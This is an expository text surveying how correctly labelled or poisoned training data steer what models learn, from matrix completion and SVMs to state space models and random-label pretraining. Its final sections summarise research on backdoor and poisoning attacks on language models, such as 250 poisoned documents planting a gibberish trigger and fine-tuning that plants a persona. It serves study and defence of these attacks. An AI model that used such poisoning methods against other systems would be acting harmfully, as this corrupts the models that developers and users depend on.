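With three or more layers, even disconnected entries are usually coupled, because every observed entry of a product $W_3W_2W_1$ depends on the whole middle matrix $W_2$. In *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun tested this on 2-by-2 matrices of rank 1 with only the diagonal observed. Two-layer models ended at rank 2 at every starting scale, while deeper models got closer to rank 1 when they started from smaller weights.

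Their formulas show how large the difference is. Let both diagonal entries be 1, and start every layer at

$$\alpha\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac13 \\ \tfrac13 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The errors on the two entries are always equal, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to both singular values of the product. At depth 2, the ratio of the singular values stays at its initial value of 4. Since they must add up to 2, they end at 1.6 and 0.4 for every $\alpha$. At depth 3, the ratio grows during training, and the smaller singular value ends at about 0.002 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.000002 for $\alpha = 0.01$.

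The proof covers blocks of equal positive entries along the diagonal and this type of starting matrix. In experiments, the same tendency appeared with unequal and noisy diagonal entries and with other optimisers. But depth does not solve the recovery problem. The three-layer model approaches the matrix of ones, but a matrix with off-diagonal entries of 2 and 0.5 would fit the data just as well.

At depth 2, the solution can also depend on the order in which the entries arrive. Suppose a two-layer model starts from a multiple of the identity, trains on the same diagonal, and so ends at the identity matrix. Training then continues with an added top right entry of 0.1, which makes the pattern connected. A rank-one fit now needs a bottom left entry of 10, but Shin and Yun prove that gradient flow makes this entry negative. The stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square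 of the largest singular value, ends at 1.45 or more. Because the weights are already large, a small change is enough to fit the new entry, and training stops close to the old solution.

Shin and Yun found a similar effect with a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5, training first on 2,000 entries and then on 3,000. The earlier training harmed two-layer models more than deeper ones. Kleinman and co-workers reported in 2024 that depth makes the problem worse, but they trained for a fixed number of steps, whereas Shin and Yun trained until the loss fell below a fixed threshold. The first 2,000 entries were almost certainly connected already, so a split into independent systems cannot explain this result. More likely, the first stage left a higher-rank solution with large weights, and the second stage changed it only slightly.

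## How correct labels can mislead a linear learner

Adding a correctly labelled example can make a linear model's predictions worse, just as adding a correct entry in matrix completion can change which kind of solution training tends to find.

### An extra regression example that raises the error

Suppose the true weights are $(1, 1, -1)$ and the only training input is $(1, 0, 0)$, with correct label 1. Gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit, $(1, 0, 0)$. For the test input $(0, 1, 1)$ it predicts 0, which is right because the second and third true weights cancel. Now add the input $(0, 0, 1)$ with its correct label, −1. The minimum-norm fit becomes $(1, 0, -1)$. The distance between the fitted and true weights falls from 1.41 to 1, but the new fit predicts −1 for the test input, so the test error rises from 0 to 1.

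The original fit has two wrong weights, whose errors cancel on this test input. The new example corrects the third weight but gives no information about the second, which the minimum-norm rule leaves at zero.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, worked out when extra correct examples raise the average error. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the test inputs, $v$ the part of the true weights that the extra examples reveal, and $u$ the part that is still missing afterwards. The mean squared error then falls by

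$$v^\top\Sigma v + 2u^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative and larger in size. If every test input is $(0, 1, 1)$, the two terms in the example are 1 and −2.

This can happen even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose two weights have true values 1 and 0, but the data so far give no information about them, so the learner leaves both at zero. An extra example in which both features and the label equal 1 determines only the sum of the weights, and the minimum-norm rule splits it equally, setting each to 0.5. If the features vary independently around zero with variances 1 and 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5.

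Raghunathan and colleagues also list conditions under which the error cannot rise. One is that the training inputs span the whole space. Another is that the test inputs vary equally in all directions, because the test error then depends on the same norm that gradient descent minimises. Adding a single input also cannot raise the error if that input is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

Unlabelled test inputs can remove the problem. The learner uses them to choose, among all weights that fit the enlarged training set, those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the original fit's. In the first example, this sets the second weight to 1, which recovers the true weights. In general, the rule projects the original fit onto a flat set that contains the true weights, using the distance that defines the test error, so the error cannot grow.

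Raghunathan and colleagues tested a version of this idea on CIFAR10 with adversarial training, which adds images altered slightly to fool the current model. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, labelled by an ordinary model, raised it to 91.8%. The same images raised the accuracy of ordinary training by only 1.2 points.

### A label fixes the side but not the margin

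For classification, take the folded points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ again, and suppose that their max-margin direction, $(0.5, 1)$, is also the true separator. Now add the folded point $(3, -1.4)$. Its label is correct, because the true separator gives it a positive output, $1.5 - 1.4 = 0.1$. But the SVM requires an output of at least 1 on every point, and the shortest weights that achieve this are now $(0.8, 1)$. The separator has turned by about 12 degrees. It now misclassifies the folded test point $(-1, 0.65)$, giving it an output of −0.15 where the true separator gives 0.15.

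The new label by itself is consistent with every separator for which $w_1/w_2$ exceeds 0.467, including the true one at 0.5. A label only determines which side of the boundary a point is on, but the SVM also keeps the boundary as far from the point as it can. The true direction would need weights of $(5, 10)$ to give the new point an output of 1, and their norm is 11.2, compared with 1.28 for $(0.8, 1)$.

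Points closer to the origin have a larger effect. The true separator also gives $(1, -0.4)$ an output of 0.1, but adding this point instead turns the max-margin separator by 28 degrees.

### The attackable rate

In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) measure how many test points an attacker could target in this way. The attacker knows the true classifier, the training set and the test point. They can add any number of correctly labelled examples, but cannot change or remove existing ones. The attackable rate is the probability that the attacker can get a random test point misclassified. It is never below the ordinary error rate, since the attacker can choose to add nothing.

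In the example above, the separator learned from the two original points equals the true one, so its error is zero. Every separator of these points has two positive weights, so it correctly classifies any folded test point with two positive coordinates. Every folded test point with a negative coordinate is attackable, because a single added point near the origin and the true boundary can make $w_1/w_2$ as large or as small as the attacker needs. If the folded test points are spread evenly over all directions on the correct side of the true boundary, the attackable rate is one half.

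The attackable rate also depends on how a learner chooses among classifiers that fit the data perfectly. Blum and colleagues show this for classifiers that label one interval of the line from 0 to 1 positive and everything else negative. Suppose every true label is negative. A learner that picks the shortest interval consistent with the data picks the empty one and can't be attacked, but one that picks the longest labels the widest gap between training points positive. With training points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, that gap runs from 0.5 to 0.9. To cause a mistake at 0.1, an attacker can add negative examples at 0.35, 0.65 and 0.8, which makes the gap from 0 to 0.2 the widest. The same method works for any test point not in the training set, so the attackable rate is 1 however much data the learner has.

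For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, Blum and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate on every distribution. In their three-dimensional construction, the inputs lie on a sphere and the true boundary is a plane that cuts the sphere in a circle. The original training points and all test points lie on this circle and have the same label, say positive. The attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first at the test point, and adds negative examples from it. These labels are correct, but the learner can't tell which circle marks the true boundary, and the two possibilities give the test point opposite labels. Any learner is therefore wrong with probability one half. Without an attacker, a learner that repeats the only label it has seen makes no mistakes.

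### One added example against the SVM

The impossibility proof puts data exactly on the boundary. If a gap of width $\gamma$ around the boundary contains no data, a low attackable rate is possible. One method covers the space with small balls and gives each test point the label of a training example in the same ball, but this can take as many as $(2/\gamma)^n$ balls in $n$ dimensions. Blum and colleagues prove that every learner needs a number of examples exponential in $n$ if the attacker can add as many points as they like.

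For the SVM, a single added example is enough. With $\gamma = \tfrac18$, there are distributions on which its expected attackable rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ (for any $\varepsilon < \tfrac1{16}$) whenever the training set has fewer than

$$\frac{e^{n/128}}{768\,\varepsilon}$$

examples. In the construction, the positive inputs are spread over half of a high-dimensional sphere, where random points are nearly perpendicular to one another. The nearest positive training example is therefore typically at least 1.3 away from a positive test point. The attacker places one negative example just across the true boundary, at most 0.25 away from the test point, and the SVM puts the test point on the negative side.

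The formula gives about 800,000 examples for an attackable rate of 1% in 2,000 dimensions. In 500 dimensions it gives only 6, which a separate bound raises to 12, so the theorem is informative only in very high dimensions.

Other learners resist a single added example much better. Blum and colleagues split the training data at random into 11 blocks, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. One added example can affect only one block, so an attacker can get a test point misclassified only if at least five of the other ten classifiers already misclassify it. The number of examples this method needs grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

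### Low overall error with chosen mistakes

The attacker prepares a different training set for each test point, so a high attackable rate does not mean that any single trained classifier makes many mistakes. In the interval example, each poisoned classifier is wrong only inside one gap. Shafahi and co-workers reported in 2018 that poisoned neural networks can also misclassify a chosen image while their overall error barely changes.

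There is a general reason why the overall error can stay low. Any classifier that fits the enlarged training set also fits the original random sample, so the usual guarantees still apply. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, state the result for a class of VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With $n$ random examples and any number of added correct ones, every perfect fit from the class has an expected error of at most order

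$$\frac{d\log(n/d)}{n}.$$

This bound is useful only when there are many more examples than $d$. A linear classifier through the origin has a VC dimension equal to its number of weights, so the bound provides no useful guarantee for an overparameterised one.

Larsen and colleagues also show that an attacker who adds examples can make learners with better guarantees lose them. The attacker sees the random examples but not the test point. Several known methods reach the best possible error, of order $d/n$, by majority vote over classifiers trained on different parts of the data. The vote helps because the classifiers tend to make different mistakes. A constant number of added examples can make many of them wrong in the same places, which brings back the factor $\log(n/d)$. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, another optimal method, can be forced to an error of one quarter even when $d = 1$.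 This algorithm keeps its guarantee if the attacker has to choose the added examples without seeing the random ones.

### Spurious features without an attacker

Ordinary data can mislead a max-margin classifier in a similar way. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use the example of photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the label in training but may not do so later. Since the animal's shape determines the label, a classifier could ignore the background. To find out why training does not ignore it, Nagarajan and colleagues restrict attention to tasks that should be easy:

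- The stable features, such as shape, determine the label perfectly by a linear rule.
- Their distribution is the same in training and testing.
- Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the stable ones.
- During training the spurious feature takes only two values, $B$ and $-B$.
- The model receives the spurious feature as a separate input.

In such tasks, a spurious feature's correlation with the label is not enough to make the learner fail. If the only stable feature always equals the label, the folded training points are $(1, B)$ for the majority and $(1, -B)$ for the minority, which contradicts the correlation. The max-margin separator is then $(1, 0)$, however rare the minority is.

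The stable features of real data vary, and a small group is less likely to contain difficult examples. Suppose the most difficult majority example is $(1, 2)$ and the most difficult minority example is $(5, -2)$. The smallest separator that uses only the stable feature and gives both an output of at least 1 is $(1, 0)$, with norm 1. The max-margin separator is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. Its norm is only 0.47 because it uses the background for the majority and the stable feature for the minority. It misclassifies $(1, -2)$, a difficult example with an unusual background. Adding that example to the training set would restore the separator $(1, 0)$.

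The general argument compares norms. Let $w_{\text{maj}}$ be the shortest weights on the stable features that give every majority example an output of at least 1. Let $w_{\min}$ do the same for the minority without putting any majority example on the wrong side. Setting the spurious weight to $1/B$ and the stable weights to $2w_{\min}$ gives every example an output of at least 1. The norm of the max-margin solution is therefore at most $\sqrt{4\|w_{\min}\|^2 + 1/B^2}$. If the spurious feature contributes $Bw_{\text{sp}} < 1$ to the majority's outputs, the stable features must contribute the rest, which requires a norm of at least $(1 - Bw_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\text{maj}}\|$. Hence

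$$Bw_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 - \frac{\sqrt{4\|w_{\min}\|^2 + 1/B^2}}{\|w_{\text{maj}}\|}.$$

In the example, the bound is 0.36 and the actual contribution is 0.67. When the contribution is close to 1, reversing the background lowers an example's output by almost 2, so an output of 1 becomes negative.

The argument assumes that fitting a larger sample requires a larger norm. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on MNIST and CIFAR10 but did not prove it. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain rarer and more difficult examples.

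### Experiments with spurious features

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a max-margin classifier to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 50,000 random features and one added spurious feature. The more strongly this feature was correlated with the label in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy was when they reversed the correlation at test time.

They also predicted obesity from a table of people's habits and body measurements. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data made no test errors. They then selected a training set in which all the labels were still correct, but the use of public transport agreed with the label in 581 cases and contradicted it in 10. The new classifier was right on 99.5% of test cases that followed this pattern and on 57.2% of those that did not.

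A correlation can also be hard to see. In a set of cat and dog photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 99.9% of the training images blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. A neural network's accuracy fell by more than 20 points on green test images. They attribute the drop to the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a copy of the picture in blue images and a negative copy in green ones. A pattern in this difference that indicates "cat" in nearly all training images therefore indicates "dog" in green ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.

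### What early training adds

Even when the max-margin separator ignores the spurious feature, training may stop before the weights get there. Take the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ with shares $p$ and $1 - p$ of the data. Under gradient flow on the exponential loss from zero,

$$\frac{w_{\text{sp}}}{w_{\text{st}}} = \frac{\log(1 + 2pt) - \log(1 + 2(1-p)t)}{\log(1 + 2pt) + \log(1 + 2(1-p)t)},$$

where $w_{\text{st}}$ is the stable weight. For $p = 0.9$ the ratio is still 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

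The first gradient step changes the spurious weight by $(2p - 1)B$ and the stable weight by 1, so the spurious weight initially grows faster if $(2p-1)B > 1$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a simplified network with separate parts for the two features. In nonlinear networks, longer training may not correct the early preference. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer ReLU network learning to detect whether exactly one of two bits is on. The data also contain a spurious linear feature, which at the strongest correlation always comes to dominate the true one.

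To test the effect of proportions alone, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated majority images until there were ten for every minority image. Duplication does not change the max-margin separator, yet networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature. On CIFAR10, even a network trained on the balanced data was not fully robust, which suggests neural networks also fail for other reasons.

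### Remedies and later replies

Repeating minority examples corrects the slow convergence but leaves the max-margin separator unchanged. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) points out that the same is true of synthetic examples placed between existing minority examples. The separator doesn't change because any separator that gives two points an output of at least 1 does the same for every point between them. Discarding majority examples can change the separator but leaves less data to learn from.

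Nagarajan and colleagues propose multiplying the minority's outputs by a constant $c < 1$ before maximising the margin. In the example with $(1, 2)$ and $(5, -2)$, $c = 0.2$ gives weights of exactly $(1, 0)$. But $c = 0.1$ gives $(1.83, -0.42)$, which relies on the background in the opposite direction. The constant therefore needs tuning, and the method requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

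Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that a non-zero spurious weight need not cause errors, and give an example with perfect test accuracy. They also show that a model can fail badly without being overparameterised. They trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label, a spurious input ten times larger agreed with the label in 90% of examples, and the rest were noise. The model fitted every training example, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the correlation was reversed. It used the spurious feature to classify the majority of examples, where that feature agreed with the label, and memorised the noise in the minority, the roughly 100 others. They prove that the max-margin separator relies more on the spurious feature than on the perfect one if the minority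 is small, there are enough noise inputs and the spurious feature is large enough.

The condition on size makes the result depend on the units of measurement. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that the max-margin classifier favours directions in which the inputs vary most, and argues that spurious features often lie in such directions. It proposes whitening the data, or rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction, as a remedy.

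Puli and colleagues aim for equal outputs on all examples instead of the largest margin. In their linear task with fewer weights than examples, only the perfect feature can produce equal outputs. They therefore use losses that rise again when an output becomes too large, and they test these losses on neural networks. The table shows accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy when classifying bird species (with background as the spurious feature), hair colour (with gender) and toxic comments (with mentions of demographic groups).

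| Method | Birds | Hair colour | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Second model trained with more weight on the first one's likely failures | 71.7% | 75.2% | 69.9% |
| Penalty on squared outputs | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, and for standard training on hair colour the standard deviation was 9.4 points. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved that result by more than 20 points.

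Requiring equal outputs within a class does not help a linear model when the stable feature varies. For $(1, 2)$ and $(5, -2)$, a linear model gives equal outputs only if its two weights are equal, which is again the max-margin direction. The remedy therefore needs a model flexible enough to map the stable feature to the same output for every example of a class. Models that flexible are often overparameterised, so many solutions can give equal outputs, and the result again depends on which one training finds.

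## Experiments on poisoned examples and on random labels

A state space model (SSM) reads a sequence one input at a time, updates a hidden state linearly at each step and computes its output from the last state. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding a single correctly labelled sequence to the training set can stop such a model from generalising to longer sequences. Damaging a model with correctly labelled examples is called clean-label poisoning, and the paper also measures its effect in practice.

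The theorem covers a simple SSM whose hidden state is a list of components. At each step, the model multiplies component $j$ by a trainable number $a_j$ and adds the new input, and its output is the sum of the components. An input of 1 that arrived $k$ steps before the end therefore adds $\sum_j a_j^k$ to the output.

### Error on longer sequences

In three of the experiments, a small teacher model labelled the data and a larger student model trained on them. The poisoned training sets also contained special sequences, whose last inputs are relatively large. On the original data, the student's numbers $a_j$ tend to grow one after another from near zero, as in greedy low-rank learning, but large last inputs push them all to grow at once. The students trained on sequences of six or seven inputs and were tested on sequences of up to 40. The table gives the average error over four runs, on a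 scale where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

| Student | Original data | With special sequences |
|---|---|---|
| SSM in the theorem's setting | 0.00127 | 0.0501 |
| SSM with all parameters trained | 0.194 | 16.62 |
| SSM followed by a nonlinear network | 0.00164 | 0.0545 |

In the first and third rows, the error grows more than 30-fold but is still only about 5% of the error of a model that outputs zero.

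This scale understates the failure in the first row. The measure compares the two models' responses to an input of 1 followed by zeros, taking the largest difference over 40 steps and dividing it by the teacher's largest response. In the theorem's setting, the teacher's response is 10 at the first step and 1 at every later step. The student matches the teacher at the first step by construction, so all of its error is in the later steps. The largest error there is about 0.5, half the correct response, but dividing by 10 reduces it to about 0.05.

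In the second row, the poisoned student is far worse than a model that outputs zero, probably because a component of its hidden state grows over time. A component that grows by 8% per step is only 1.5 times larger after five steps, and other components can cancel the excess, but after 39 steps it is 20 times larger. Even without the special sequences, this student's error was 19%, so it had not generalised especially well.

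Larger students trained on sequences of nine or ten inputs were less affected. Their errors rose from 0.0073 to 0.035, from 0.12 to 1.2 and from 0.047 to 0.089. The starting weights also differed between the two sets of experiments, so sequence length may not be the only cause.

The poison also made up a large part of the training data. Slutzky and colleagues added 10 special sequences to 8 original ones in the second setting, and 20 to 20 in the third. In the first two settings, they also chose starting weights similar to those in the theorem, with the numbers $a_j$ of two components only about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. Greedy learning eventually amplifies this small difference until one component dominates, whereas the special sequences make both grow together. An ordinary random start rarely puts two components so close together. The third setting did not start with components this close,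 and poisoning still raised the error there.

### Targeted errors on images

Slutzky and colleagues also tested S4, a neural network built from SSMs, on CIFAR10 images presented as sequences. They added between 500 and 5,000 poisoned images to 45,000 original training images. The poisoned images were training images with their labels unchanged and with added noise too faint for people to notice. The noise came from an existing attack method, adapted so that nearly all of it fell at the end of the sequence, and was meant to make the network misclassify 10 or 20 chosen test images.

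| Targeted images | Added examples | Accuracy on targets before | Accuracy on targets after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 70% | 10% |
| 10 | 2,500 | 80% | 0% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 90% | 0% |
| 20 | 500 | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 2,500 | 80% | 0% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 85% | 0% |

The fourth row is weak evidence because the network classified only 5 of the 20 targets correctly before the poisoning. Every network in the experiment had a validation accuracy of at least 72%, and a network with that accuracy would classify 5 or fewer of 20 randomly chosen images correctly less than once in 10,000 times. In the other five rows combined, the number of correct answers fell from 57 out of 70 to 1.

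The theorem concerns a general failure on longer sequences, but in this experiment all the sequences have the same length and overall accuracy stays at 72% or more. The damage therefore resembles the chosen mistakes that the attackable rate measures for linear learners. The experiment does not show that SSMs are especially vulnerable, because it includes no other type of network and no noise placed elsewhere in the sequence. Slutzky and colleagues note that other noise patterns could work too.

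### Later work on state space models

When they presented the work in November 2025, Slutzky and colleagues left two tasks for future research, analysing more complicated SSMs such as Mamba, which underlies several language models, and developing practical defences. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) analyses Mamba with corrupted examples, but those examples are in the prompt and have wrong labels.

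*Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026), a theoretical follow-up, shows another way in which a few sequences can determine what an SSM learns. It studies classification with the exponential loss and sequences of different lengths. An SSM applies the same matrix once per step, so the output for a longer sequence can contain a higher power of the weights. Suppose the output grows like $\rho^2$ for a short sequence and $\rho^4$ for a long one, where $\rho$ is the norm of the weights. At $\rho = 3$ the outputs are 9 and 81, so the coefficients of the two examples in the gradient are $e^{-9}$ and $e^{-81}$, and the short sequence drives practically all further training.

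Katzhendler and colleagues prove that the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of a modified margin problem. In this problem, only the examples with the slowest-growing outputs have to reach a margin of 1, while the others only have to be classified correctly. The proof assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the direction converges and that each output grows like a whole-number power of $\rho$. If these assumptions hold, a single short, correctly labelled sequence could determine the limit instead of all the longer ones. Whether that would harm predictions depends on the data.

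### Random labels before true ones

Earlier training can have a similar effect to poisoned examples, even when every label in the final training set is correct. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave it a random label. They trained image classifiers on these copies until the networks had memorised the labels, then continued training on the original images with their true labels.

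With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard ResNet18 network reached 56.0% test accuracy on CIFAR10 after this treatment, compared with 84.8% from an ordinary random start. Both versions classified every training image correctly. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four types of network on four datasets, with test accuracy falling by up to 40 percentage points. Using more randomly labelled copies lowered it further. The first stage can produce a harmful start from the images alone, without their true labels.

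They also measured how far the weights moved in each stage, relative to the norm of the final weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the weights moved by 0.87 when the network memorised the random labels, then by only 0.21 when it trained on the true labels. Training on the true labels from an ordinary start moved the weights by 0.95. The second stage seems to have changed the memorising network just enough to fit the true labels.

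This resembles least squares, where gradient descent converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point. In linear classification, the starting point stops mattering in the limit, but that result does not extend to deep networks.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that the inner layers of a network have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. In matrix completion, too, a first stage of training can leave large, higher-rank weights that the second stage hardly changes. This may explain Liu and colleagues' result, but they did not measure rank.

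Random labels are not always harmful. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) proves that a two-stage method still converges if the first stage uses random labels on a small dataset. The proof assumes unlimited correctly labelled data in the second stage, which makes it much harder for a bad solution to fit the data. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) proves, for a single layer and simple data, that training on random labels can usefully align the first layer's weights.

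### What repairs the damage

Liu and colleagues repeated the second stage with the common aids of augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and momentum. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, averaged over five runs.

| Aids in the second stage | Ordinary start | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
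| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each aid on its own recovers most of the accuracy lost by starting from random labels, and any two bring accuracy to within a percentage point of the result from an ordinary start. All three together add 39 points after random labels, compared with 10 from an ordinary start.

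Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation does more for generalisation than researchers had assumed, because it also steers training away from bad regions long before the network fits the data. But in their own table, momentum alone closes almost the whole gap, although it adds no penalty to the loss and no new images. Momentum does change the effective step size, since at their setting of 0.9 each gradient eventually contributes ten times as much to the weights as it would without momentum. They acknowledge that unusual step sizes might also help plain SGD escape the bad regions, and they deliberately kept to standard ones. Their result therefore shows that plain SGD cannot undo the bad start at these step sizes. It does not show that the remedy has to be an explicit penalty.

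With all three aids, the weights moved a distance of 12.4 times their final norm. Their norm at the start of the second stage must therefore have been at least 11.4 times their final norm. Much of the distance is shrinkage, presumably from weight decay, and the distance does not measure how much the network's predictions changed.

### Escaping through label noise

Random label errors can also help a network escape a bad solution if they change at every step, as Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) explain in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. When a network fits every example exactly, the gradient of the squared loss is zero for each example, so SGD stops changing the weights, however bad the solution is. Adding a new random error of $\pm\sigma$ to each label at every step keeps the weights moving.

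A model with two weights and the output $uv$ shows where they go. If the label is 1, the exact fits form the curve $uv = 1$. Let $r$ be the current error, including the label noise. An SGD step changes $u$ to $u - \eta rv$ and $v$ to $v - \eta ru$, and therefore

$$u^2 - v^2 \;\to\; (1 - \eta^2r^2)\,(u^2 - v^2).$$

Without noise, $r$ goes to zero and $u^2 - v^2$ settles at a value that depends on the start. With noise, $r$ does not go to zero, and $u^2 - v^2$ shrinks towards zero, halving roughly every 250 steps for $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The weights eventually fluctuate around $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, where the curve is closest to the origin. The loss is also flattest there, because the sum of its second derivatives at points on the curve is $u^2 + v^2$. All points on the curve give the same output in this model, so the example shows how noise selects a solution but not whether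 that solution generalises better.

Damian and colleagues prove a general version for smooth models that start close to an exact fit. SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of

$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and, for small steps, $R$ is a quarter of the sum of the second derivatives of the loss. Larger steps and smaller batches thus strengthen the preference for flat solutions. The theorem does not guarantee a lower test error.

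One experiment started with a ResNet18 that had been prepared using random labels, so that it fitted the true CIFAR10 labels but had a test accuracy of only 48%. Further training without augmentation or weight decay, with each label flipped with probability 0.2 at every step, brought it within 1% of the accuracy that SGD reaches from an ordinary start. A network that had reached 76% through full-batch training recovered completely. In both cases, test accuracy rose as the loss became flatter.

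In the first stage of Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the random labels stayed fixed, so the network could memorise them. The theory may also help to explain why momentum worked so well in that experiment, because momentum of 0.9 increases $\lambda$ tenfold in Damian and colleagues' formula. But the formula applies to training with label noise, which Liu and colleagues did not use in the second stage.

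### Poisoning of language models

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call an attack clean-label if a human would judge every altered example to be correctly labelled. They warn that much of the terminology comes from classification and does not fully fit models that generate text. Much of the evidence on language models concerns backdoors, unwanted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The poisoned examples usually demonstrate the unwanted behaviour directly, so their labels are not clean.

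The largest such study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

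Clean text probably gives so little protection because it does not contain the trigger and so does not contradict the backdoor. A large model can fit both. However, further training on clean text alone gradually weakened a second backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

More clean data can make poison more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned two language models on 600 poisoned examples and varied the number of clean ones. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the models showed the planted persona in at most 8.3% of tests that used a particular name. With 20,000, the rate was 71.9% for one model and 77.3% for the other. The clean examples are harmless by themselves but change what the models learn from the poisoned ones.

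*HalluProbe* (2026) notes that clean-label backdoors, which use correctly labelled examples, are generally weaker than mislabelled ones, but that defences that look for suspicious labels are less likely to catch them. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a defence that compares training data with verified examples. Comparing inputs might detect the special sequences in the SSM experiments, because their last inputs are unusually large, but it could also discard useful data, since those sequences are correct.

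### How damage grows with the share of poison

Poison can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger or target. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this as the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on clean data. In their training runs, the increase was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

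The simplest theory predicts $a = 2$. Suppose that clean examples have the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and poisoned ones $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$. The average loss is then lowest at $\theta = \varepsilon$, where the loss on clean data is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove the same quadratic scaling for smooth losses with a non-degenerate minimum. The poison shifts the minimum by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage is proportional to the square of the shift.

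To obtain other exponents, they analyse a linear regression in which rare clean examples are very large. The probability that an example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, and the learner clips large values at a level $\tau$. A low $\tau$ loses information from the rare examples, while a high $\tau$ gives the poison more influence. With a fixed number of examples per weight, the damage is of order

$$\tau^{-q} + \varepsilon\tau^2,$$

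and the best choice of $\tau$ reduces it to order $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. If the number of examples per weight goes to infinity before $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the damage is instead of order

$$\left(\tau^{-(q-1)} + \varepsilon\tau\right)^2,$$

which at best is $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. In the first case, a poisoned example can badly distort a single weight because few clean examples counteract it. In the second, every weight receives both kinds of example, and the clean ones dilute the poison.

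For $q = 2$ the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Reducing the share of poison by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage by a factor of 10 or 100, compared with 10,000 in the smooth case. Simulations of the regression model confirmed both exponents. The link to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the clipping level, but their argument depends on several assumptions about the shape of the loss.

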